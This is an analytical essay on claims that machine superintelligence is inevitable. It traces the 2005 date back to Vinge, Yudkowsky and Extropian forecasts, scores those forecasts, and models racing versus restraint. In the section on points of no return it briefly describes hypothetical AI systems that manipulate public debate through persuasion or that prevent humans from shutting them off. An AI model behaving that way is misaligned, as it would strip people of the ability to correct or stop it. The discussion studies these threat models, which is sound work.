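# Claims that a technology is inevitable, and the 2005 date for machine superintelligence

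## What it means to call a technology inevitable

To call a technology inevitable is to claim that it will arrive whatever people choose to do. Writers have made that claim about many inventions, and since the 1990s some have made it about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some attached a year as well. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said in 1993 that he would be surprised to see greater-than-human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030, and by 2001 other people had taken 2005 as a target or a deadline. The year passed without it. Whether that counts against inevitability depends on what a speaker means by the word, and people use it for at least four different claims:

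- The technology will arrive some day.
- It will arrive by a given year.
- It will arrive whatever anyone chooses.
- Nobody can stop it any longer.

The "some day" claim is the mildest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's general version, as summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture*, is that people will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological efforts do not cease. Whether those efforts continue is partly up to people, so someone can accept Bostrom's conjecture and still deny that any particular machine is coming whatever people do.

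Forecasters can predict when a technology will arrive and still think people could delay it. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Their forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause.

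To call a technology inevitable, in the strict sense, is to claim that it will come whatever anyone chooses. This claim often goes with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Someone who says it is too late to stop a technology concedes that choices once mattered, which a determinist denies.

### Near-certainty without a date

Simple arithmetic shows how much these claims differ. Suppose a technology has a constant annual rate of arrival, r. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718, so the chance that it has arrived is 1 − e^(−rt). When r is small, it is close to the annual chance of arrival, which is the probability that the technology arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before.

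If r = 3%, arrival within 200 years is 99.8% likely, which most people would call inevitable. The median wait is 23 years, but the middle 90% of the probability runs from about 2 years to about 100. A person could therefore be almost certain that the technology will arrive and have almost no idea whether it will come this decade or next century.

Even the "most likely year" is little help in judging when a technology will arrive. With a constant rate, the most likely year is always the first one, at just under 3%, while the average wait is 33 years. Forecasters run into a milder version of this problem. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had to add a note to *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of AI progress, to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) and that their medians were somewhat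 later.

Now suppose that some form of restraint, such as a treaty or a cut in funding, halves the rate to 1.5%.

| Years from now | Chance of arrival, r = 3% | Chance of arrival, r = 1.5% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 14% | 12 |
| 23 | 50% | 29% | 21 |
| 50 | 78% | 53% | 25 |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 17 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 95% | 5 |

Restraint barely changes the probability that the technology arrives within 200 years, but it doubles the median wait from 23 years to 46. People alive at the start would care mostly about that delay. Near-certainty that a technology will arrive some day therefore doesn't justify predicting a date or concluding that choice is irrelevant.

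The constant rate is a simplification. If the rate is already very high, reducing it proportionally delays the technology only a little. For example, halving a rate of 50% a year moves the median arrival time from about 17 months to about 33. But if the rate falls over time, the technology may never arrive. Bostrom's proviso matters here, because a rate that starts at 3% a year and halves every 20 years gives only a 58% chance that the technology ever arrives.

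### Independence from choice

The table suggests a definition. A technology's arrival by a given year is independent of choice to the extent that its chance of arriving by then is the same whether people make a full effort to build it or hold back. In the example, arrival is nearly independent of choice over 200 years but depends heavily on it over 50.

The comparison also has to specify the kind of restraint. One company stopping alone might not change the outcome, even if a ban enforced by every government would change it greatly. People who call a technology inevitable often go from "I can't stop this" to "nobody can", which does not follow.

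*AI 2040*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, is an example of a well-specified claim that a technology's arrival depends on choice, because it names the restraint and gives a date with and without it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have come in 2030, but decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction, so it is not evidence that such a delay is achievable.

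Whether restraint would work is a separate question from whether people will try it. In the December 2026 post *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reported the views of a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing of any kind, voluntary or mandated, would delay "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) by a year or more. The post defines TED-AI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When Oscar added the panel's delays to existing forecasts that assumed no extra slowing, the median date moved later by 7 to 9 months.

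Those numbers are not clear evidence of inevitability, because they combine how likely people are to slow development with how much a slowdown would delay the technology. Some of the forecasters' reasons concern whether people will slow down. For example, a long slowdown would need government action, which they thought more likely after an AI-caused catastrophe. Other reasons concern the effect of a slowdown, such as how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone. Only these reasons bear on whether the technology would arrive whatever people chose. Even if a forecast that nobody will hold back comes true, the technology will have arrived because of people's choices.

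### Claims that waiting can test

Nobody can refute an undated claim by waiting. If a technology has not arrived after 50 years, the person who said it would arrive "some day" can say so again, and at a constant rate of 3% a year, the chance that it arrives within the next 200 years is still 99.8%. Waiting does count against particular rates. If the rate is 3%, a century without arrival has only a 5% chance, so by then a sensible observer would suspect a lower rate. But the believer can accept the lower rate and still believe the technology will arrive some day. Refuting that belief would take a different sort of evidence, such as a proof that the technology is physically impossible.

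A dated forecast can be proved wrong, provided its author has also defined the event. The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, gave both dates and definitions in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gave even odds that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields would follow AGI within four years, and that AI able to produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year, given labs and factories, would follow AGI within ten. A forecast of "superintelligence by 2040" could therefore be right under one of these last two definitions and wrong under the other.

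The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If AGI in Alexander's sense arrives in 2030, his 25% forecast for 2027 scores (0.25 − 0)², or 0.0625; his 50% forecast for 2034 scores (0.5 − 1)², or 0.25; and his 75% forecast for 2045 scores (0.75 − 1)², or 0.0625. The average is 0.125. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2045, the average is about 0.29, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% every time.

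A forecaster is well calibrated if predicted events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely occur. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. Whether one technology arrives is not enough, since even an event with a 25% chance happens a quarter of the time. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve, because a forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who can tell the wet days from the dry ones gets a better Brier score.

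People can also check and correct a detailed forecast before its final date, which they can't do with a forecast of "some day". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with events and found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary July update raised that figure to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues interpreted new estimates as putting AI's speed-up of AI research five months ahead of the scenario.

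### When it becomes too late

The claim that nobody can stop a technology any longer implies a point of no return, the last moment when people could still have prevented the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo brought this idea into arguments about AI dates with *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He argued that people planning their careers around AI risk should care less about the day an AI holds political control than about the day they "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which might come years earlier. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them. In another, the AI is weak at everything except persuasion, and it has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

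Kokotajlo's point of no return concerns a catastrophe. The creation of superintelligence is a separate outcome, and the last moment to prevent it can come before or after that point. Astral Codex Ten defines the point of no return as the time when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Alexander gave even odds there that the gap between AGI and that point would be less than ten years. On his view, the machine most likely arrives first and people still have some time. In Kokotajlo's persuasion example, people lose their chance before any very capable machine exists. A claim that "it is too late" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies what can no longer be prevented.

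One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that he had treated the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it depends on which interventions are possible. The reader gave the example of a falling ball. A ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so a net that can hold it only below 19.6 metres per second must catch it within two seconds, while a net that can hold it at up to twice that speed has four. The point of no return therefore depends on the net. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had always meant the influence of a particular "we". The reader then argued that influence is probably lost gradually, with some lost when OpenAI was founded and some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on the problem, so there is no reason to expect a single date. Kokotajlo answered that he measured loss from the influence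 people have now, so the point comes when most of that influence is gone. This definition keeps the concept useful for planning, but it also means that two people with different resources can disagree about whether the point has passed and both be right.

In *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025), Gabriel Alfour drew a distinction more relevant to inevitability, between a hard and a soft point of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems can prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn the systems off but will not want to, for instance because the economy, the military or their own romantic relationships have become too entangled with AI. In a fuller version, he described the soft point as a lack of "geopolitical will". Alfour thinks the soft point will quite likely come first and is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one.

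A commenter objected to the word "irrecoverable", asking how a lack of political will could be a point of no return when political will comes and goes. The commenter imagined a collapse in the labour market that brings an anti-AI movement to power by election, or a Chinese leader who decides that superintelligence must be stopped. Alfour conceded that he had written the definition badly. He meant a situation in which institutions are so captive that no independent will to govern is left, rather than a period in which regulation is unpopular.

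The reply works as a definition, but it moves the burden of proof. Anyone who claims that society has passed a soft point must identify what would keep the will to stop from returning, not just observe that nobody is trying to stop. Without such a barrier, calls for restraint do resurface. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote that if the technology could be slowed effectively, "we think that would likely be a good thing" (quoted by a critic in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause*, 2026). This is weak evidence of will, since it is one company's conditional wish and the same statement emphasizes competitive pressure and the lack of global coordination. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the will to slow down never returns once lost.

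Even if the will returns, it may return too late. Suppose it returns at a rate of 5% a year and the technology is ten years off. The arrival formula above then gives a 39% chance that the will returns in time. If the technology is two years off, the chance is about 10%.

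## How superintelligence came to be tied to the year 2005

The year 2005 was originally the early end of a range. In March 1993, Vinge gave a talk at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He spoke about what he called the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the very rapid change he expected to follow. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that it would happen within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years to keep his date from moving. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

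Vinge based this on the growth of computing power. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge didn't explain how he got his two dates, but they nearly coincide with Moravec's. He also expected the software to take many false starts, so that thinking machines would come only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. That makes 2005 look like a best-case date.

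Vinge's date range was less precise than it looks. He counted four routes to the Singularity, any of which would be enough: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He attached no probability to the word "surprised", and he allowed that the Singularity might never happen. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the brain could have been ten billion times more powerful than the computers of 1992. If so, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s. But he thought competition would bring about the Singularity if it was possible at all.

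Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, told a conference that friends now asked him whether things were on schedule. He answered that he still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, on the timetable he had given in 1993.

### A target chosen to beat nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did as much as anyone to develop the case that AI could kill everyone, used 2005 differently, as the date he hoped for. In 1999 he was about twenty and wanted superintelligence built as soon as possible. He wrote often to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. In a message headed *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) guessed that AI would arrive in 2020 if he wasn't running things, and added, "I'd *like* to have it done by 2005." In October he posted a "hoped-for timeline" in which little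 happened until 2007, when a body called the Singularity Institute would book all the world's spare computing power for one day the following January.

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published a long strategy document. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less able than humans and repeatedly redesign itself until it surpassed them. Yudkowsky's announcement of the Plan gave the target date as 2010, "assuming we get started soon". The Plan itself gave 2010, with 2005 preferable, and warned that this was "not the most likely date".

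The argument for those years started from estimates of when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others arrived first. Yudkowsky called these "current rate, no Singularity" dates. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. By nanotechnology he meant machines able to build things atom by atom, as the engineer Eric Drexler had described. A 1995 magazine article had quoted Drexler as predicting it for 2015. Yudkowsky adjusted for later news and gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. After more reports of breakthroughs and investment, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier.

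Nanotechnology was expected about ten years before AI, and Yudkowsky thought that order would be fatal. He expected states and other organisations to rush towards military uses, try to keep the technology from everyone else, and immediately use it for blackmail or attack. He argued that the built-in limits of nuclear weapons had helped prevent nuclear war, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack those limits. He admitted that he found the descent into war hard to picture and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. Still, his projection of the future without intervention ended "with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons".

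He then asked which technology people could bring forward. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and hard to accelerate. AI was only ten years behind, and he thought money and talent could easily speed it up. Anyone who wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, with enough power to prevent the war, therefore had to finish AI at least a decade earlier than it would otherwise arrive.

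Yudkowsky's own percentages show why he preferred 2005 to 2010. If his whole probability curve for nanotechnology moves two years earlier along with its midpoint, and the probability outside each interval is split evenly between earlier and later dates, nanotechnology has about a 17% chance of arriving before 2005, 50% before 2010 and more than 97% before 2020. An AI project would then have had a 50% chance of finishing before nanotechnology arrived if it was done in 2010, and about an 83% chance if it was done in 2005.

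He was gloomier elsewhere in the Plan, in a passage on what to do if nanotechnology came first. He wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but that the deadline increasingly looked "more on the order of 2005". Meeting it was "not impossible, but it's damned tenuous". He was asking for only about $100,000 to begin, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive three years.

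The deadline was only as reliable as the nanotechnology forecast behind it, which rested on news stories and the guesses of enthusiasts. The Plan also assumed that superintelligence would save humanity. Yudkowsky wrote that people could not afford to be "picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity they got. If a hastily built superintelligence is itself likely to kill everyone, as he later came to believe, then the argument for hurrying fails even if every date in the Plan is right.

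No known text from these years uses the phrase "point of no return" for 2005. The nearest match is the Plan's deadline, but there 2005 was the last good chance to *build* superintelligence before something else destroyed the world, not the last chance to prevent a disaster caused by AI. Yudkowsky also did not think that all would be lost after the deadline. He suggested preparing survival stations in space and designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, which could run on the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He thought that even a nuclear war would probably set humanity back ten to fifty years, after which the survivors would face the same race.

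### What people expected

In the 2001 version of his essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a target date. He would like it to happen in 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of achieving that through AI with $100 million a year. The Singularity Institute, which he had already helped found, hoped to finish in about 2008.

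Despite that remark, he did make forecasts, and they were later than the target. In a January 2002 message he gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that 2008 to 2015 had been his real guess, and that he had widened it at both ends until the Singularity no longer seemed very likely to fall outside the range. By that account, his forecast used 2005 in much the same way as Vinge's had, as the date before which the event was unlikely, though their latest dates differed by ten years.

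His dates had been getting earlier. One list member remembered him saying 2035, then 2025, then 2008. Yudkowsky's reply (2001) gave four reasons:

- He believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously imagined the whole human race pooling its computing power for the purpose.
- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, he reasoned, so the brain uses its huge number of them to do in one step what a faster machine could do in sequence.
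- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI somewhat faster.
- He had stopped asking how absurd it was to think he would ever collect a pension, and started asking when he would have to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity.

The first three are reasons, good or bad, to expect the event sooner. The fourth is a reason to plan for an early date. Someone who wants to be sure of finishing a task before an event has to allow for it coming early, even if a later date is more likely, just as a traveller who must not miss a train allows for bad traffic. If that person then gives the planning date as the expected date, the forecast moves earlier although nothing about the world has changed. Yudkowsky gave the fourth reason as part of why his date had shifted, so some of the movement towards 2008 may have come from treating a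 planning date as an expected one.

One member of the list, Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who worked on internet equipment, did make a firm forecast close to 2005. In *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, Clemmensen (2001) recalled that in 1996 he had predicted a Singularity no later than 2006, and said he still thought so. He added that he had told another member to disregard any prediction made more than a year ahead. Six months later, after someone on the list had cited the 2006 prediction, Yudkowsky wrote that Clemmensen was the only person he knew of who had made it. Clemmensen (2002) replied that the date was "arbitrary" and that he had said "within ten years" in 1996, which gave 2006. He wrote that it was a guess, though "not completely ridiculous".

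Clemmensen gave two arguments for keeping the guess. If progress is exponential, he argued, most people will not see the evidence until shortly before the Singularity. And if superintelligence needs only one more breakthrough on existing computers, an individual or a small group could create it without warning. Either argument could be true, but both would support any other year equally well. Both also imply that a lack of visible progress in 2004, for example, would not have counted against 2006.

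Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, an undated introduction to the people working to bring about the Singularity, reported that they all expected it between the time of writing and about 2030. The earliest dates predicted for a "hard take-off", a sudden runaway of self-improvement, were 2005 to 2010. The FAQ also said that Singularitarians saw the Singularity as inevitable, which was why they concentrated on making it safe.

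A single year seemed meaningful partly because of how the FAQ pictured the event. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next in half the time. If the first design takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series is over within four years. Under that assumption, it hardly matters whether a forecaster dates the start or the end of the process. This is a strong assumption because it requires every doubling to be as easy as the last and nothing outside the computer, such as building a chip factory, to slow the process down.

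The FAQ used "inevitable" loosely. It claimed that the Singularity would come soon unless something terrible happened first, not that it would come whatever anyone did. Worley wrote that most Singularitarians agreed that if there was no Singularity by 2030, a disaster would probably have prevented it, perhaps permanently.

### Why work for something inevitable?

The Extropians had argued about this in April 1999. Lyle Burkhead asked the list whether the Singularity was inevitable, in the sense that it would happen whatever any particular person did, or contingent. Burkhead didn't believe it would happen, and in a passage that Burkhead (1999) quoted later that year, another member recalled him giving the list all his reasons. He was addressing people who said the Singularity was coming anyway but also wanted help to bring it about. If it was going to happen regardless, he asked, why should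 he spend time and money on it rather than on something that depended on what he did?

A member signing as "Dan" replied that the Singularity was contingent in a trivial sense, since humanity had enough nuclear weapons to kill everyone, but that a Singularity of some kind, perhaps reached by another species, was "totally inevitable". Jason Spencer (1999) was willing to accept that for the universe as a whole, but not for the Earth. He thought a Singularity on Earth was highly likely, but wrote that inevitability was "another order of magnitude altogether".

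Clemmensen (1999) answered Burkhead's challenge: "The Singularity is inevitable, but its timing is not." He argued that hastening it was worth the effort because it would do little for people who died before it came, and because humanity was very likely in a race between the Singularity and a catastrophe such as war, plague or a comet. He added that people might be able to influence whether the Singularity went well, although he doubted it.

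The first reason answers Burkhead, since a delay matters even to someone who is certain of the outcome. The third would also answer him if Clemmensen were wrong to doubt it. But the second contradicts what Clemmensen had just said. If a comet or a war could end humanity first, the Singularity is not inevitable, and working to bring it forward could change whether it happens at all. That is a better reply to Burkhead than Clemmensen's own, but it requires dropping the word "inevitable", which Burkhead was objecting to.

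Yudkowsky stopped calling the Singularity inevitable, and in 1999 he described it as "absolutely contingent." He thought it would never happen if self-replicating nanomachines consumed the planet first. He expected it to occur eventually as long as some humans survived, but he also expected someone to destroy the planet eventually if it did not occur. He believed these two outcomes were the only "realistic stable states."

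### A model with two endings

A small model shows what Yudkowsky's argument establishes. Suppose that each year brings a 2% chance of a Singularity and a 1% chance that humanity destroys itself, and that neither can be undone. Together they make 3% a year, the rate in the earlier example, so one or the other is almost certain within two centuries. The chance that it is the Singularity is

2% ÷ (2% + 1%) = 2/3.

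Both halves of Yudkowsky's answer hold in this model. The Singularity is contingent, because a third of the time it never comes, but it is certain if humanity avoids destroying itself. People's choices also matter, because halving the yearly risk of destruction raises the chance of a Singularity from 67% to 80%.

However, the model does not support any particular date. With yearly chances of 0.2% and 0.1%, the answer is still two-thirds, but the average wait for either outcome rises from 33 years to 333. Yudkowsky knew this. In an essay from the same period, which Ben Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he described superintelligence and extinction as two "attractors" and wrote that it did not matter whether the world took a thousand years or a billion to fall into one of them. His belief that the world would reach one of them soon was a separate guess,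 based on the nanotechnology forecast.

Now add a third ending. Suppose that each year also brings a 1% chance that people agree to stop short of superintelligence, get the risk of self-destruction under control, and make both arrangements last for good. The chance of a Singularity falls to

2% ÷ (2% + 1% + 1%) = 1/2,

with a quarter each for destruction and lasting restraint. Survival no longer guarantees a Singularity either. Of the futures in which humanity is not destroyed, a third end in restraint.

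Yudkowsky denied that such an ending was realistic, and his best argument would be that no human agreement lasts forever. If restraint, once established, had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would last a century on average. Assuming that neither a Singularity nor destruction could happen while it lasted, the eventual chance of a Singularity would go back up to two-thirds. Restraint would then only delay the outcome, but the average wait for a Singularity or destruction would double from 33 years to 67.

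Even without any agreement, the world might never reach either a Singularity or destruction if the yearly chances of both fall fast enough, as with a single technology. They might fall because the remaining technical problems get harder and governments get better at avoiding war. Yudkowsky's two-outcome claim therefore depends on how long restraint can last and how risks change over time, and his message gave no evidence about either.

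### How ranges became single years

In 2007, Kevin Kelly's post *The Maes-Garreau Point*, on his blog The Technium, charted all the predictions of the Singularity that he and a researcher could find, along with the birth dates of the people who had made them. He wanted to know whether people tend to predict that wonderful technologies will arrive just in time for them to enjoy. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* later found almost no support for this hypothesis in forecasts of human-level AI. Kelly's method required one year per person, and he used 2005 for Yudkowsky and 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

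Readers who knew the original predictions objected to Kelly's chart, which gave no references for its dates. Bostrom had spread his probability widely over the twenty-first century and beyond, so no single year could represent his view, least of all 2004. The figure for Yudkowsky was the bottom of his range. One critic compared this to hearing that between 100 and 500 people had attended an event and reporting an estimate of 100. The chart was also inconsistent. It listed the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky under 2070, although he had also said that the wait would most likely be 5 to 500 years. Taking the low end of that range, as Kelly had with Yudkowsky, would have produced a far earlier date.

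These mistakes harmed the record more than they harmed Kelly's argument. Yudkowsky would have been about 41 in 2020, so his whole range fell within his expected lifetime. A more serious objection to Kelly's argument concerned who appeared on the chart. People who expect superintelligence in two hundred years have little reason to announce it, and a search for the word "Singularity" misses those who discussed the same thing under another name. The critic proposed asking living experts for ranges with probabilities attached, and choosing the experts by some criterion other than having made a prediction.

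The chart is misleading about 2005, though. Yudkowsky had called that year a target for the Singularity and had put the likelier dates three to ten years later, but a reader would conclude that he had predicted it for 2005. The same treatment would turn Vinge's "surprised before 2005" into "expected in 2005", which is nearly the opposite of what he said.

### How the claims have fared

Yudkowsky has since told readers to regard anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. In another version of this notice, he added that his writing from 2002 and 2003 was doubtful too. His early forecasts can still be checked for accuracy, even though he has disowned them. Garfinkel counts the early predictions about nanotechnology and AI among Yudkowsky's clear failures. He adds that Yudkowsky's accounts of his early mistakes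 mostly concern why he took so long to worry that a superintelligence might not share human values, rather than these predictions.

The claims come out as follows, as of December 2026.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge: surprising before 2005 | Forecast without a probability | Right |
| Vinge: surprising after 2030 | Forecast without a probability | Open until the end of 2030 |
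| Yudkowsky: seed AI by 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | Missed |
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020 | Forecast at 95% | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: Singularity between 2005 and 2020 | Forecast without a probability | Wrong |
| Clemmensen: Singularity no later than 2006 | Forecast without a probability | Wrong |
| Worley's FAQ: a Singularity by 2030, or else probably a disaster | Forecast without a probability | Open until the end of 2030 |
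| Yudkowsky: eventually either Singularity or destruction | Claim without a date | Waiting cannot refute it |

Vinge deserves little credit for the first row, because hardly anyone in 1993 expected superintelligence within twelve years. His original phrase, "within thirty years", would have expired in 2023, so he benefited from the more careful version.

Yudkowsky's project missed its target, but this is limited evidence about his judgement of what was possible, since he had made success by 2005 depend on a hundred million dollars a year that nobody gave him. We can learn more from the world's survival past the supposed deadline. Drexler's kind of nanotechnology did not arrive by 2005 or by 2020, so the danger that had justified the hurry never appeared. Yudkowsky's three probabilities for its arrival (95% for the wide interval, 65% for the narrow one and 50% by 2012) earn an average Brier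 score of 0.525, about twice as bad as answering 50% each time. All three failed for the same reason, so they amount to one large error. We still don't know what would have happened if the technology had come.

Garfinkel admitted that he cherry-picked his examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. In later reflections on his post, he nevertheless refused to compare the forecast Yudkowsky made at twenty to a silly school essay, because few people that age conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it. One critic replied that in a new field a mixed record is "the price of entry", and that people without failed predictions have mostly made no large claims. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but thought this was a separate question from whether to trust his probabilities. That distinction seems right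 for the 2005 claims, since Yudkowsky took superintelligence seriously long before most people did but was badly wrong about the technology on which he based his deadline.

His date for AI was more accurate than his date for nanotechnology. In 1999 he guessed that other researchers, working without him, would develop AI in 2020, which was too early. But if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now forecast, his guess will have been off by about seven years, more than twenty years ahead, and the arrival will fall within Vinge's range, three years before it ends.

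## The view that superintelligence will come whatever anyone chooses

Vinge predicted when the Singularity would come, and he also argued that competition would keep anyone from preventing it. Other writers base their case for inevitability on the order in which technologies appear, or on the number of different ways to build an intelligent machine.

### Competition

Vinge wrote that if the Singularity could happen it would, even if every government was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In steps, the argument runs:

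1. People can reach superintelligence through a series of advances in automation.
2. Each advance gives whoever has it a large advantage over rivals who lack it.
3. No government can stop all its rivals from making the next advance.
4. So a government that forbids an advance loses the advantage without preventing the advance.
5. Governments and companies know this, and at least one of them will always act on it.

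Therefore someone will build superintelligence, even if every government fears it.

Vinge took the third step for granted, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave reasons for it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks powerful AI is so simple to make that it almost emerges by itself from data and computing power, and that its creation was "probably inevitable" from the moment people invented the transistor. He argues that if one company refused to build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and he could see no way to persuade or force them to stop. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion because his company is building AI, though that doesn't make it false.

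The argument can be written as a game in which two states, A and B, each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. Each cell shows the value of the outcome to A, then to B, using invented numbers.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both build and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It needs two conditions to make "build" the best choice in every case:

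- Building alone is better than mutual restraint (5 beats 3).
- Building alongside a rival is better than letting the rival build alone (1 beats 0).

A company in this situation can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep building. Anthropic took roughly this position in June 2026, when it welcomed an effective slowdown in principle but pointed to competitive pressure.

These payoffs leave out the danger of the machine itself. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, objects that if Americans can understand why building superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that superintelligence destroys both states, whoever builds it, and that each state values this outcome at −10. The expected payoffs become:

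| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A builds | 2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

Building alone is now worse than mutual restraint. With these numbers, that is true whenever the risk of disaster is above about 13%. But if B builds anyway, A still does better by building too, since the danger is the same either way and building gets A a share of the benefits. So each side wants to do whatever the other does, and A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to hold back too.

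Vinge's claim about frightened governments therefore also requires each government to expect that some rival will build superintelligence. The more rivals there are, the more plausible this is. If A has nine rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all nine hold back is 39%. Borretti answers that there are few rivals in practice. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and two countries in the race.

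Racing might also make disaster more likely, because competitors have less time to be careful. If the risk is 20% with one builder but 30% with two, A gets −2.3 by joining the race and −2 by staying out. A then does best by holding back, whatever B does. The case for competition is therefore strongest if governments think the danger is small or nonexistent. Vinge himself thought human extinction was one of the possible results.

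Amodei's own proposals also weaken the third premise. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks could slow them by a few years and give democracies time to build more carefully. He writes that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". If so, governments have some power over when their rivals get powerful AI. Amodei could reply that the controls only delay it. He also reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even these measures because there is so much money to be made. Their rejection is evidence that people will choose not to hold back, but it doesn't show that holding back would fail.

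### The order of discovery

Competition gives people a reason to build a technology once they can. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, have an argument about why people become able to build it in the first place. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

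1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so people discover technologies in a largely fixed order.
2. Once the preconditions for a technology exist, someone soon develops it.
3. If a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, people can delay it but can't give it up for good.
4. AI that fully replaces human workers offers such advantages.

Therefore someone will build it.

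This conclusion is about full automation, not superintelligence. In April 2025, Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to exceed human abilities across a broad range but didn't find "superintelligence" a very useful concept.

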